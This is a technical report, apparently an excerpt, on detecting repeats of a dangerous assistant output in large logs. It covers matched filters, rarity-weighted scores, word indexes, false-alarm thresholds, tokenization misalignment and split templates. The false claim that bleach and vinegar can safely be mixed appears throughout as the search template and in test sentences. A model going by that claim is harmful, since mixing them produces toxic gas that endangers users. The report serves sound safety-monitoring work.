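Rare words should still count for more than common ones, because finding "bleach" in the right place is better evidence of a recurrence than finding "a" there. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a stretch of text is with and without the pattern, can determine how much more each word should count. The derivation below for the bleach example is this report's own, not a published result, and assumes a very simple model of how an assistant repeats itself.

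Suppose that when the output recurs, the assistant keeps each template word with probability q. Otherwise it draws a word at random from the background frequencies, where p_a is the frequency of word a. In unrelated text, every word is drawn at random from the same frequencies.

Consider a position where the template has word a. If the log also has a, the assistant either kept the word, with probability q, or drew the same word by chance, with probability (1 − q)p_a. In unrelated text the probability of a is p_a. The match therefore adds

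log((q + (1 − q)p_a) / p_a)

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

If the log has some other word b, the probability is (1 − q)p_b in a recurrence and p_b in unrelated text. The frequency p_b cancels in the ratio, so a mismatch always adds log(1 − q), which is negative. The model treats the words as independent, so the score for the whole stretch is the sum over all positions.

With base-2 logarithms the score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the likelihood ratio. If q = 0.9, a match adds about 4.2 bits for a word with a frequency of 0.05 and about 19.8 bits for a word with a frequency of 0.000001. A mismatch subtracts about 3.3 bits. A match on the rare word counts for nearly five times as much as a match on the common one, whereas whitening would have made it count for more than 50,000 times as much.

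The next table uses the word frequencies assumed earlier, with q = 0.9. A match scores 6.5 bits on a common word, 19.8 on "bleach", and 16.5 on any of the other five words.

| Stretch of the log | Matches | Weighted score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A (exact copy) | 12 | 141.0 |
| Sentence B ("get" replaces "make") | 11 | 131.2 |
| Sentence D ("can't" replaces "can") | 11 | 131.2 |
| You can safely mix water and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner. | 11 | 117.9 |
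| One may safely mix bleach with vinegar for an even stronger cleaner. | 6 | 82.1 |
| You can heat tap water and salt to make a simple brine. | 6 | 19.0 |

The last two sentences show why weighting is useful. Both match the template at six positions, but one repeats the dangerous advice and the other is a recipe for salt water. Their weighted scores differ by 63 bits. Weighting also ranks sentence B above the harmless sentence about water and vinegar, which the match count cannot do.

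Weighting doesn't help with sentence D. "Can" and "make" are both common words, so replacing either has the same effect on the score. A provider could set q closer to 1 for "can" so that replacing it lowers the score more, but this would also lower the score of a dangerous copy that says "could safely mix".

The weighted search is still a cross-correlation. The program replaces each 1 in the template's sequences with that word's match score minus its mismatch score, then adds the constant m log(1 − q) at every lag. In this sense the method is still a linear filter, but its weights come from the likelihood ratio instead of the signal-to-noise ratio.

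The derivation also shows when the simpler scores are right. If all words are equally common, every match adds the same amount, so the weighted score and the match count give the same ranking. If q is far smaller than the frequency of any word in the template, the weighted score is almost proportional to the whitened one. Whitening therefore suits copies in which almost every word has changed, but a provider has little chance of finding those in a single sentence.

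The model is crude because real assistants don't pick replacements at random. They are much more likely to replace "make" with "get" than with "giraffe". The model also treats words as independent, but "you can" and "to make a" are stock phrases in recipes and instructions, so the 19 bits for the brine sentence overstate the evidence that it is a recurrence. The provider also has to estimate the word frequencies, which vary between logs. "Bleach" will be much more common in the log of a cleaning company's assistant.

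Other fields have used similar scores for decades. Atallah and colleagues extended their method to weighted matches with intrusion detection in mind, where the symbols are events on a computer system and some events matter more for security than others. *Basic local alignment search tool*, the paper that introduced the DNA and protein search program BLAST, describes a scoring scheme that adds points for plausible replacements as well as identical units, and subtracts points for unlikely replacements. The closest equivalent for words would be to score "get" and "make" by their similarity in meaning. This requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

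### The cost of scoring every position

One-hot encoding is useful for explaining the score, but a program doesn't need to store it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 items, encoding a log of 200 million words this way would produce 20 trillion zeros and ones. The program can instead keep the word numbers and add the appropriate weight whenever two are equal.

This direct search takes on the order of nm steps, which for the bleach sentence is the 2.4 billion calculated earlier. If the provider only wants stretches with at most one changed word, the program can move to the next position at the second mismatch, so it will usually need only two or three comparisons per position.

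The fast Fourier transform is slower than the direct search for a template this short. It correlates one pair of sequences in order n log m steps if the program first divides the log into overlapping pieces twice as long as the template, a standard trick that *Pattern Matching under Polynomial Transformation* (2011) describes. One-hot encoding needs a separate correlation for each different word in the template. The bleach sentence has 12 words, all different, and the base-2 logarithm of 12 is about 3.6, so the transform takes roughly 43 steps per position, each more complicated than one of the direct search's 12.

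For DNA, however, which has only four letters, the Fourier transform method can take fewer steps than direct search. Shu and Li compared HIV genomes of 9,000 to 10,000 letters. With a template that long, direct search takes more than 9,000 steps per position, while four correlations by Fourier transform take around 53.

Long texts fall between these cases, because they have many different words but repeat some of them often. In the 1980s, Karl Abrahamson and S. Rao Kosaraju independently found a way to combine the two approaches. Their method uses the Fourier transform for common symbols. For each occurrence of a rare symbol in the log, it adds one to the score of every lag that would line up that occurrence with the same symbol in the template. Nicolae and Rajasekaran (2016), in *On pattern matching with k mismatches and few don't cares*, call this second step "marking".

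The combined method takes order n√(m log m) steps. For a template of 10,000 words, that is about 365 steps per position, compared with 10,000 for the direct search. A provider might need a template that long to compare the entire transcript of an AI agent's work with its log. For the 12-word bleach sentence, the combined method takes between 6 and 7 steps per position, and the overhead of the Fourier transform would probably cancel the saving.

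The bound has hardly changed since. *Faster Algorithms for Text-to-Pattern Hamming Distances* (Chan, Jin and colleagues, 2023) removed the logarithm, leaving order n√m. Most recent progress concerns approximate counts. *Faster Approximate Text-to-Pattern Hamming Distances via Near-Optimal Sumset Estimation* (Fischer, Kirkpatrick and Nakos, 2026) reduced the time needed to estimate every Hamming distance to within a small percentage. Uznański, working with the language model GPT 6.1, then improved on that result for moderate accuracy in *Approximate Hamming Convolution via Rectangular Matrix Multiplication* (2026). His method runs in close to n steps if the error can be as large as m^(−1/8), which is about 10 per cent for a template of 100 million words. These results matter for the theory of string matching but are of no use to a provider searching for one sentence.

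### Searching for at most k mismatches

A provider usually needs only the stretches that are close to the template, and a program can find those faster than it can compute the exact score of every position. Algorithms from the 1980s list every stretch with at most k mismatches in order nk steps. *Faster Approximate Pattern Matching* (Charalampopoulos, Kociumaka and Wellnitz, 2020) credits the first of these to Gad Landau and Uzi Vishkin. Researchers now call their method "kangaroo jumping". The program prepares a data structure that gives the length of the next matching run in a single step, so it can jump from one mismatch to the next and stop after k + 1 jumps.

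Filtering can save even more work. Nicolae and Rajasekaran explain that if a program picks any 2k positions in the template, a stretch with at most k mismatches must match at k or more of them. For k = 1, the program could pick the positions of "bleach" and "vinegar". A copy with at most one replaced word still has at least one of the two in place, so the program can ignore every part of the log that contains neither.

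A word index makes those places easy to find because it lists every position where each word occurs. At the frequencies assumed earlier, the log of 200 million words contains "bleach" about 200 times and "vinegar" about 2,000 times. For each occurrence, the program works out where the template would have to start and checks the 12 words there. This takes about 26,000 comparisons, roughly 1/90,000 as many as the direct search, and finds the same copies.

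The index also works with the weighted score. A stretch that matches none of the six rarer words can score at most 19.0 bits, the score the brine sentence gets by matching all six common words. If the provider flags only stretches that score more than 19.0 bits, every flagged stretch must match at least one rarer word. The program can therefore look up the six rarer words in the index, check about 10,200 candidates, and find everything that a full correlation would flag.

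A hash table is faster still for exact copies. It converts each 12-word stretch of the log into a short code and stores the stretch's positions under that code, so one lookup finds every copy of sentence A. Changing one word gives a completely different code, so the lookup misses sentence B. A Bloom filter, which is similar to a hash table but more compact, has the same limitation. The MemFree system uses one to stop language models from reproducing text word for word. Storing shorter pieces helps because sentence B still begins with the template's first six words.

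### When correlation is worth its cost

The best way to compute a matched-filter score for the bleach sentence is to find candidates with an index and score only those. The index takes time to build, but a company that expects to investigate many incidents can reuse it for each new template.

A full scan makes more sense than an index when the template has no rare words. Suppose an assistant tells a child in danger, "You do not need to tell anyone about this." Every word is common, so an index would return millions of candidates. A full scan is simpler and may be just as fast. It also makes sense for a single search of a log that has no index, because the program would have to read the whole log to build one.

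Correlation can also find copies whose matching symbols are scattered. Many fast search programs start from a seed, an unbroken run of symbols that matches exactly, and miss any copy that doesn't contain one. Veksler-Lublinksy, Barash and colleagues (2008), in *FASH*, built a DNA search tool on the Fourier transform because, unlike BLAST, it needs no seed, so the tool can detect distant relatives of a sequence even if the matching letters are spread out. DNA has so few letters that a single letter makes a poor index entry. According to *Correlation over Decomposed Signals*, two random sequences with four equally common letters will match at about a quarter of their positions. A single word such as "bleach" is much more distinctive, so text searches usually don't need a long seed.

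Some methods save time by accepting a risk of missing matches. In *On–line Approximate String Matching with Bounded Errors*, Kiwi, Navarro and Telha let their program miss each occurrence with a small probability, which on average allows it to skip most of the text. This could be sensible for a first estimate of how often a problem occurs, but a provider that has to contact every user who received the bleach advice would be better off with a method that finds all copies within the chosen limit.

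### Speech and images

Recorded speech and images are already signals, so a matched filter can work on them without one-hot encoding. Their numbers measure loudness or brightness, so the differences between them are meaningful. Video needs one more step, because each frame contains many values. *Circulant temporal encoding for video retrieval and temporal alignment* (2015) describes a method that represents each frame as a list of numbers, correlates each entry over time, and adds the results. The sum has the same structure as the one for one-hot text, with one correlation per entry instead of one per word, and its peak shows how far to shift one video to line it up with the other. A matched filter could find a repeated audio clip or a reposted image. It would probably miss the bleach sentence if a voice assistant said it at a different speed or in a different voice, because the sound wave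 would change. A provider could avoid that problem by transcribing the speech and searching the text.

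## Thresholds and false alarms in a large log

A matched filter gives every position in the log a score, and the program flags positions that score at or above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more recurrences but also raises more false alarms. With a threshold of 12, a search for the bleach sentence flags only exact copies. At 11, it also flags copies with one changed word and any other text that shares 11 words with the template.

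### Matches by chance

How low the threshold can go depends on how often unrelated text resembles the template. A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose that at each of the 12 positions an unrelated word has a 1 per cent chance of matching the template's word, and that the positions are independent. The probability of exactly j matches at one lag is then

C(12, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(12 − j),

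where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of 12. The probability of six or more matches comes to about 9 in 10 billion. A log of a billion words has about a billion lags, so a threshold of 6 should produce about 0.9 chance alarms in the whole log. A threshold of 5 should produce about 75.

The next table compares these alarms with the detection rate for two kinds of recurrence: light edits, where each template word stays in place with probability 0.9, and heavy edits, where that probability is 0.6.

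| Threshold | Chance alarms in a billion lags | Light edits found | Heavy edits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,600 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 75 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.9 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 7 | 0.008 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 99.6% | 44% |
| 11 | almost none | 66% | 2% |

If the model were right, a threshold of 8 would catch nearly all lightly edited repeats with almost no false alarms. For heavily edited repeats, a lower threshold would catch more but also raise more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 would raise the detection rate by ten percentage points and add about 74 alarms, which a reviewer could read in an hour. Lowering it again to 4 would raise the detection rate by only four more points and add more than 4,500 alarms.

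Chance alarms grow in proportion to the length of the log, so a trillion words would produce about 880 at a threshold of 6. They also grow with the number of templates. *Practical Methods for Continuous Gravitational Wave Detection using Pulsar Timing Data* (2012) states that in astronomical searches, the false-alarm probability for N templates is N times the probability for one, as long as the probability for one is small. A provider searching a billion words for 100 unsafe sentences of this length can therefore expect about 88 chance alarms at a threshold of 6.

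A slightly higher threshold offsets the extra chance alarms from using many templates. Raising it from 6 to 7 cuts chance alarms by a factor of more than 100, so all 100 templates together would produce fewer than one alarm. *Hierarchical search strategy for the detection of gravitational waves from coalescing binaries* similarly finds that the necessary threshold barely depends on the number of templates when the false-alarm probability is low.

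The calculation is even simpler for the score that weights words by rarity, because that score is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio averages 1 over unrelated text, so the ratio can reach 2^b at no more than one lag in 2^b. A threshold of 30 bits therefore allows at most about one false alarm in a billion (about 2^30) lags. If the log doubles in length, the threshold must rise by one bit to keep the same limit on the expected number of false alarms. This calculation also assumes that words are independent.

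### Why real text matches more often

The chance model greatly underestimates the number of false alarms because words in real text are not independent. If the six common words that the brine recipe shares with the template fell at random, they would land in the right places about once in a trillion lags. An assistant that gives cooking and household advice will write sentences of this form much more often.

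A harmless tip can score even higher. "You can safely mix vinegar and water to make a gentle cleaner" matches at nine positions, which the model predicts less than once in a quadrillion lags. Its weighted score is about 78 bits. Thresholds of 8 words and 30 bits, which looked safe in the model, would both flag it.

The errors in the text model come mainly from links between words within a stretch, and dependence between neighbouring lags matters less. *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2022) calls it naive to multiply the chance of an alarm by the number of trials, since this treats different moments as independent. In a recording, one disturbance can cross the threshold at several neighbouring moments. But the 12 words of the bleach template are all different, so each word in the log can match at only one lag.

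Language models add to the problem because they reuse patterns more than people do. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues made an early measurement of this in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). They labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences of labels that recurred across a collection. In summaries of film reviews, 95 per cent of the models' outputs contained at least one of the common six-label sequences, compared with 38 per cent of human texts. The gap narrowed to 88 against 83 per cent in medical reviews, because people also write those to a formula.

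A repeated grammatical pattern doesn't necessarily produce a high match count. In one of Shaib and colleagues' examples, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" has the same pattern as "a humorous insight into the perceived class", but only the first word matches. Studies that count the words themselves are more relevant. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared eight million tokens of model text with eight million of human text. The ratio of distinct four-word sequences to all four-word sequences was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people wrote it 870 times. At the models' rate, the phrase would appear about 350,000 times in a billion words. The chance model, which gives each word a 1 per cent chance of matching, predicts ten.

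Repetition is especially common when a model answers the same request more than once. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 recent models 112 writing tasks, up to ten times each, and checked how often the answers to a task opened with the same five words. Their scores imply that Mistral Large, the most repetitive model, began about 92 per cent of its answers to a typical task the same way, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least repetitive, did so for about 32 per cent. Greetings such as "Hi Carol" explain only a little of this. If thousands of users ask an assistant how to clean a bathroom, many of the answers will probably start alike, whether or not their advice is safe.

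Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also compared repeated answers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. One of their measures runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.09 for answers to randomly paired prompts, 0.18 for two models answering the same prompt, and 0.26 for one model answering the same prompt twice. Between 2024 and 2026, repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Some of those measures concern layout or tone, so the trend doesn't directly predict match counts, but it gives no reason to expect fewer false alarms from newer models.

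The favourite phrases also differ between models. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found patterns that models used more than 1,000 times as often as people, and these patterns varied between model families. Suppressing some favourites can also lead a model to overuse others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that models began to overuse new character names after 20 overused ones were banned. A provider should therefore measure false alarms on its own assistant's log, and again after a major update.

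### Setting the threshold from the data

Seismologists usually set the threshold from the recording itself, often using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. A few real earthquakes with very high scores hardly change the MAD, but they could noticeably raise the standard deviation.

The threshold is then a multiple of the MAD. *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) used nine times the MAD of each day's scores, or about six standard deviations in Gaussian noise, to search for aftershocks of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China. The choice of multiple greatly affects the number of detections. The Southern California Earthquake Data Center's *The QTM Seismicity Catalog* lists 1.81 million earthquakes at 9.5 times the MAD and about 900,000 at 12 times.

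Setting the threshold at a fixed multiple of the MAD doesn't guarantee a fixed number of false alarms. Muir, Fernando and Barrett (2023), in *False positives are common in single-station template matching*, searched simulated noise that contained no earthquakes. With the worst of nine settings, a threshold of eight times the MAD would give about 15 false matches per template over the 1,480 days that the InSight lander operated on Mars. A hundred templates would give about one a day. They consider these figures a lower bound, because real recordings contain patterns that the simulated noise lacked.

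The MAD rule fails for counts of matching words. In the chance model, 89 per cent of stretches have no words that match the template, so the median score and the MAD are both 0. Nine times the MAD is then also 0, and the program would flag the entire log. A provider can still apply the rule's underlying idea by measuring the background scores and setting the threshold high enough to keep the number of alarms manageable.

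Measuring the false alarm rate requires a background free of real recurrences, but nobody knows in advance where the recurrences are. For earthquakes, Slinkard, Schaff and colleagues (2014), in *Multistation Validation of Waveform Correlation Techniques as Applied to Broad Regional Monitoring*, solved this by running each template backwards. A reversed template has the same length and frequencies as the original but matches no real earthquake, so all its detections are false. One reversed template began to trigger at a correlation of about 0.27, which showed where noise started to cause detections for that template. The team had first tried thresholds based on Gaussian noise, but these let through far more false alarms than intended. *Improving the background estimation technique in the GstLAL inspiral pipeline* (2020) found that the same method works for gravitational waves.

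Reversing the word order of the unsafe sentence would make a poor decoy. "Cleaner stronger a make to vinegar and bleach mix safely can you" keeps the original word frequencies but loses the stock phrases that cause many of the false alarms. A better decoy would keep the grammar and change the subject, as in "You can quickly fold paper and ribbon to make a prettier lantern." Near matches to several such decoys would show roughly how many false alarms the form of the sentence causes, but not how many come from harmless remarks about bleach.

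### Sentences that no threshold separates

Some harmless remarks about bleach are the hardest cases for the filter. Sentence D, the correct warning, ties with sentence B, which repeats the dangerous advice, on both the match count and the weighted score. A threshold of 11 matches flags both sentences, and a threshold of 12 flags neither.

Some harmless outputs score higher than sentence B because they contain the whole template.

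| Output | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I can't confirm that you can safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner. | Refusal that repeats the request | 12 |
| The claim "You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner" is false. | Quotation in a correction | 12 |
| A chatbot told a user, "You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner." | Summary of a news report | 12 |

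A provider that raises the threshold to 12 to remove warnings like D will keep these three outputs but lose B. Outputs like these three may also become more common after an incident, as users read about it and ask the assistant whether the claim is true. Astronomers have a similar problem with brief instrument faults. According to *Assessing a Template-Based Approach for Core-Collapse Supernova Gravitational-Wave Detection* (2024), such faults caused some of the highest-scoring false detections, which no threshold would remove.

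One reply is that the filter only selects outputs for people to review, and a reviewer can quickly see that sentence D is a warning. *Detection of gravitational wave bursts by interferometric detectors* uses this reasoning to justify a low threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, since the signals are weak and a later comparison with other detectors can discard the false alarms. At that threshold, the filters would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Raising it to 5.20 would cut the rate to a tenth of that.

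The reply is sound as long as someone checks each flag before the provider acts on it. Slinkard and colleagues could confirm 65 to 75 per cent of the detections at each station, mostly because another station had recorded the same event. A log has no second station, so a reader or another program has to check the flags. If the provider instead sends an automatic correction to every flagged user, people who received the warning in sentence D may conclude that the warning was wrong. Review also can't catch missed recurrences, since the reviewer never sees them.

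### When most flags are wrong

In a large log, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than recurrences. Suppose a log of 10 million outputs contains 100 recurrences, and a search finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other outputs, or about 10,000. Only about 1 per cent of the flagged outputs are then recurrences. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 per cent.

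These rates are per output, but the filter can raise a false alarm at every lag within an output. For 200-word answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about one false alarm in 200,000 lags. The chance model reaches that rate at a threshold of 4. Real text matches more often than the model predicts, so the threshold would probably have to be higher.

Whether it is good enough for 1 per cent of flags to be recurrences depends on how much work the review takes. At 30 seconds per flag, one person would need about 84 hours to review 10,100 flags, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. That seems reasonable when the advice could put someone in hospital, and recurrences are about 1,000 times more common among the flagged outputs than in the log as a whole. The same search with 100 templates could produce a million flags, which would take one person more than four years to review.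 Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every recurrence may also start to skim.

### Measuring both kinds of error

A provider can estimate the false-alarm rate by searching text that it knows doesn't contain the template's claim. The text should come from the same assistant, so that it contains the same stock phrases. One way to get such text is to remove from the log every output that mentions bleach. Any flag in the remaining text is a false alarm, unless the assistant used a brand name instead of "bleach".

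Text that looks clean may still contain a few recurrences. Zhu and colleagues took their noise examples from quiet stretches between known earthquakes without checking them by hand, and they warn that some may contain small aftershocks. Even if the search raises no alarms in a million clean outputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 in a million, or 30 in 10 million. Removing every mention of bleach also removes warnings like sentence D, so reviewers need to count those warnings separately among the flags from the full log.

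The provider can estimate the detection rate by planting known copies of the output in a duplicate of the log and counting how many the search finds. *Peak Performance in Matched Filtering* (2026) used planted signals to test a fast screening step, counting a miss whenever the screen rejected a signal that the full filter would have detected. The screen missed about 27 per cent of such signals with one poor choice of reference template, and about 3.5 per cent with a better one. A provider could test a word index or any other shortcut in the same way.

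If the search finds 180 of 200 planted copies, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The estimate applies only to the kind of copy planted. With a threshold of 8, for example, the search would find every copy like sentence B and none like sentence E, which matches the template at only one position. A more realistic test would be to ask the same version of the assistant the original user's question many times, have people pick out the answers that repeat the dangerous claim, and plant those.

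The provider should also have people read some of the outputs that the search did not flag. It would learn little from a simple random sample when recurrences are rare. If the search missed 25 recurrences among nearly 10 million unflagged outputs, a sample of 10,000 would include any of them only about 2 per cent of the time. Even if the sample contained none, the search could still have missed about 3,000.

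Reading more of the outputs just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose the threshold is 6 and 9,000 outputs have a best score of 4 or 5. If reviewers read a random 900 of these and find three recurrences, the best estimate is that the whole group contains 30, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 90. Reviewers should still sample some outputs with very low scores, because sentences like E score that low.

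For the bleach sentence, searching the log for the word "bleach" is a better check. If the word occurs once in a million words, as assumed earlier, 10 million outputs of 200 words contain it about 2,000 times. One person could read these passages in about 17 hours and would find nearly every missed recurrence, including sentence E. A sentence such as "You do not need to tell anyone about this" has no rare word to search for, so the provider would have to rely on planted copies and sampling.

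## Shifts, inserted words and changed order

The detection rates given earlier for each threshold assumed that a recurrence keeps the template's words in place, except for those it replaces. An inserted word breaks this assumption. Sentence C keeps all 12 of the template's words in order and adds only "white", but it scores lower than the harmless tip about mixing vinegar and water.

### Moving a whole sentence and moving part of one

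Engineers use "time shift" for two different problems, and a matched filter solves only one of them, a shift of the whole pattern. The program slides the template to every lag, so Sentence A scores 12 out of 12 whether it is the first sentence in the log or the last.

If part of the pattern moves relative to the rest, no single lag fits all of it. The table shows the template laid under sentence C at two neighbouring lags, counted from the start of the sentence, with matches in bold.

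| Sentence C | you | can | safely | mix | bleach | and | white | vinegar | to | make | a | stronger | cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 0 | **you** | **can** | **safely** | **mix** | **bleach** | **and** | vinegar | to | make | a | stronger | cleaner | – |
| Lag 1 | – | you | can | safely | mix | bleach | and | **vinegar** | **to** | **make** | **a** | **stronger** | **cleaner** |

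Sentence C scores 6 at each lag, so a threshold of 8, which seemed safe for lightly edited copies, misses it. With words weighted by rarity, it scores about 52 bits at lag 0 and 49 at lag 1, while the vinegar-and-water tip scores 78, so no threshold on either score flags sentence C without also flagging the tip.

More generally, let d_j be the number of places by which the template's word j has moved. If the copy starts at lag k, then

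c[k + d] = the number of words with d_j = d,

plus any accidental matches. The filter's best score is therefore the size of the largest group of words that moved together.

The effect of one inserted word depends on its position. An insertion after the first i words splits the template's 12 words into groups of i and 12 − i, and the score is the size of the larger group, so an insertion in the middle lowers the score most. "You can also safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner" still scores 10. With a threshold of 8, the filter detects insertions in eight of the 11 gaps between the template's words and misses those in the three gaps nearest the middle, including the exact middle, where sentence C has its extra word.

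Further insertions make more groups. "You can safely mix household bleach and white vinegar to make a much stronger cleaner" has groups of 4, 2, 4 and 2, so its best score is 4. In the chance model, a threshold that low produces about 4,600 false alarms in a billion lags. Deleting a word has a similar effect, but it can also cancel an earlier insertion and realign the remaining words.

### How logs get out of step

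Assistants add words like "white" themselves, but the way a provider stores and reads its log can also shift part of a sentence. Dividing text into tokens is a common cause. Most tokenizers, the programs that do this, attach a space to the word after it, so a word can have one form after a space and another after a quotation mark or at the start of a line. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, give the example of "together", which may be one token after a space but two ("to" and "gether") without one. They counted 5,178 words in one OpenAI vocabulary that are a single token in one form and two or more in the other. With capital letters, a word can have up to six forms.

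The two forms may have no tokens in common. A table in *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) shows "signature" as a single token after a space and as "sign" plus "ature" without one. If "vinegar" were split similarly when the assistant put it in quotation marks, the template would no longer match that word, and every later token would shift by at least one place.

A log may also hold different tokens for the same text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?* that a tokenizer always produces the same tokens from the same text, but that many other token sequences can spell that text too. A model sometimes writes one of these, such as "T" followed by "he" instead of "The". If the log stores the model's original tokens and the provider makes its template by tokenizing the sentence, their tokens can differ.

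This seems to be rare. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) had four small models answer arithmetic and school maths questions, then turned the answers into text and back into tokens. The tokens changed in up to 5.2 per cent of answers from the weakest model and in no more than 0.4 per cent from the others. At most 0.08 per cent of all tokens were affected, which would put a changed token in about 1 per cent of 12-token stretches. However, 209 of the 274 changes altered the number of tokens, mostly by merging two into one, so they shifted every token after them.

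Formatting marks can act as extra words. If the assistant puts "bleach" in bold, the stored text may have a pair of asterisks on each side of it. A program that treats each pair as a word gets groups of 4, 1 and 7, so the best score is 7.

An output can also be split across two records. Many assistants send their answers in pieces as they write, and a log may store each piece separately. If a program searches 200-word pieces one at a time, a 12-word sentence crosses a boundary when it begins at any of 11 out of every 200 word positions, or 5.5 per cent of the time. At worst, six words fall on each side and neither piece scores more than 6.

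Overlapping the pieces solves this. A sentence of m words always fits inside one piece if each piece repeats at least the last m − 1 words of the one before. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a guide to software that checks an assistant's answers as it writes them, sets a default of 200 new tokens per check plus the previous 50, which is enough for a template of up to 51 tokens. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that smaller pieces reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span two pieces. Delay doesn't matter when searching an old log, so the provider can put each answer back together first. This is essential if the log stores pieces in the order the system sent them, because parts of other users' answers may lie between the two halves of a sentence.

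Skipping lags to save time causes a different kind of miss. The bleach sentence has 12 different words, so an exact copy scores 12 at the right lag and 0 at the lags on either side. A program that scores only every fourth lag will miss about three quarters of exact copies, and the nearby scores will give no sign of them. In a sound recording, a template that is off by a tiny fraction of a second may still score almost as high as at the right lag, because the wave has hardly changed.

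### Stretched echoes

Sonar engineers have a similar problem with moving targets. A sonar sends out a pulse of sound and uses a matched filter to look for its echo. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Generalized Sinusoidal Frequency Modulated Waveform* (2018) points out that the filter fits the echo exactly only if the target is stationary relative to the sonar. The Doppler effect compresses the echo from an approaching target and stretches the echo from a receding one.

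To measure the loss, engineers calculate the filter's response to a delayed and stretched copy of its own pulse. For a real-valued pulse s(t), this is

χ(τ, η) = √η ∫ s(t) s(η(t + τ)) dt, where η = (1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c).

Here τ is the delay, v is the speed at which the target approaches, and c is the speed of sound. Sliding the template changes τ but not η, so it can line up one part of the echo while the rest drifts out of alignment.

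Even a small stretch can ruin the match. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so for a target approaching at 10 metres per second, η is about 1.013. The echo of a one-second tone at 1,000 cycles per second is then about 13 cycles out of step by its end. According to *Introduction to the Analysis of Low-Frequency Gravitational Wave Data*, a drift of one cycle over the observation is enough to destroy the filter's sensitivity to a steady tone. The template's peaks line up with the echo's peaks in some places and its troughs in others, so the products cancel.

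Displacement lowers the score less in text, because a displaced word adds nothing to the match count but doesn't subtract from it. Sentence C therefore keeps half its score.

The usual remedy for a stretched echo is a bank of filters, one for each plausible amount of stretch. *Doppler Resilient Waveforms with Perfect Autocorrelation* explains that, for a certain family of coded radar pulses, even a slight error in the assumed Doppler shift can produce high scores at the wrong delays. The bank therefore has to cover the range of shifts in fine steps, which can take a lot of computation. The paper's solution is to design pulses that tolerate the shift, but a provider can't do the same because it cannot choose how its assistant will word a dangerous answer.

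A bank for text would hold copies of the template with wildcards in the gaps between words. The template "You can safely mix bleach and [any word] vinegar to make a stronger cleaner" gives sentence C a score of 12. Covering one inserted word in any gap takes 11 such templates, two inserted words take 66, and three take 286. More templates also mean more false alarms, and other methods can allow for insertions with less computation.

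### Cleaning the text first

Searching words instead of tokens avoids the tokenizer problems. The program can convert both the log and the template to lowercase, strip their punctuation and formatting marks, and rejoin broken answers. It should also record where each cleaned word came from, so a reviewer can see the original passage.

If the log holds only tokens, the program can first turn them back into text. Land and Meister propose marking word boundaries and capitals with separate tokens, so that a whole word keeps the same form wherever it appears. But a model has to be trained with such a vocabulary from the start, and they proposed it to improve language modelling, not log searches.

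Cleaning doesn't remove "white", because it is a real word. Deleting common words that seem to carry little meaning is risky, because lists of such words sometimes include "not". Without "not", the warning "You can not safely mix bleach and vinegar" would become identical to the dangerous claim.

### Splitting the template

A program can allow for inserted words by splitting the template into pieces and letting the distance between them vary. For example, it could split the bleach sentence into two six-word halves, "you can safely mix bleach and" and "vinegar to make a stronger cleaner", and score each half at every lag. For each position of the first half, it takes the best of five scores for the second half, from two places before where that half should begin to two places after, and adds it to the first half's score.

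In sentence C, the first half scores 6 and the second half scores 6 one place later than expected, for a total of 12 out of 12. Scoring the halves separately adds little computing time because the program calculates each half's score only once per lag.

The disadvantage is that the second half gets five chances to match by accident instead of one. In the chance model, a threshold of 6 would produce about 4.4 false alarms in a billion lags, compared with 0.9 for the unsplit template. Raising the threshold by one word, to 7, reduces this to about 0.04, which more than offsets the increase. Real text will produce more false alarms than the model predicts, because the flexibility also raises the scores of harmless sentences. "You can heat tap water and sea salt to make a simple brine" scores 3 against the whole template but 6 against the two halves.

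A single extra word can still fall inside one of the halves. At worst, it splits that half into two groups of three, so the total never drops below 9, whereas the unsplit template's total can drop to 6.

Two places of slack are not enough for "bleach and a generous cup of white vinegar", which adds five words. A slack of five would cover it, but the second half would then have 11 chances to match by accident. Using more pieces also adds chances for accidental matches, because each piece has its own set. If the pieces are single words with plenty of slack, the program is only checking whether the words occur near each other.

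### Edit distance

Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements, doesn't require deciding where to cut. Sentences B, C and D are all at distance 1 from the template.

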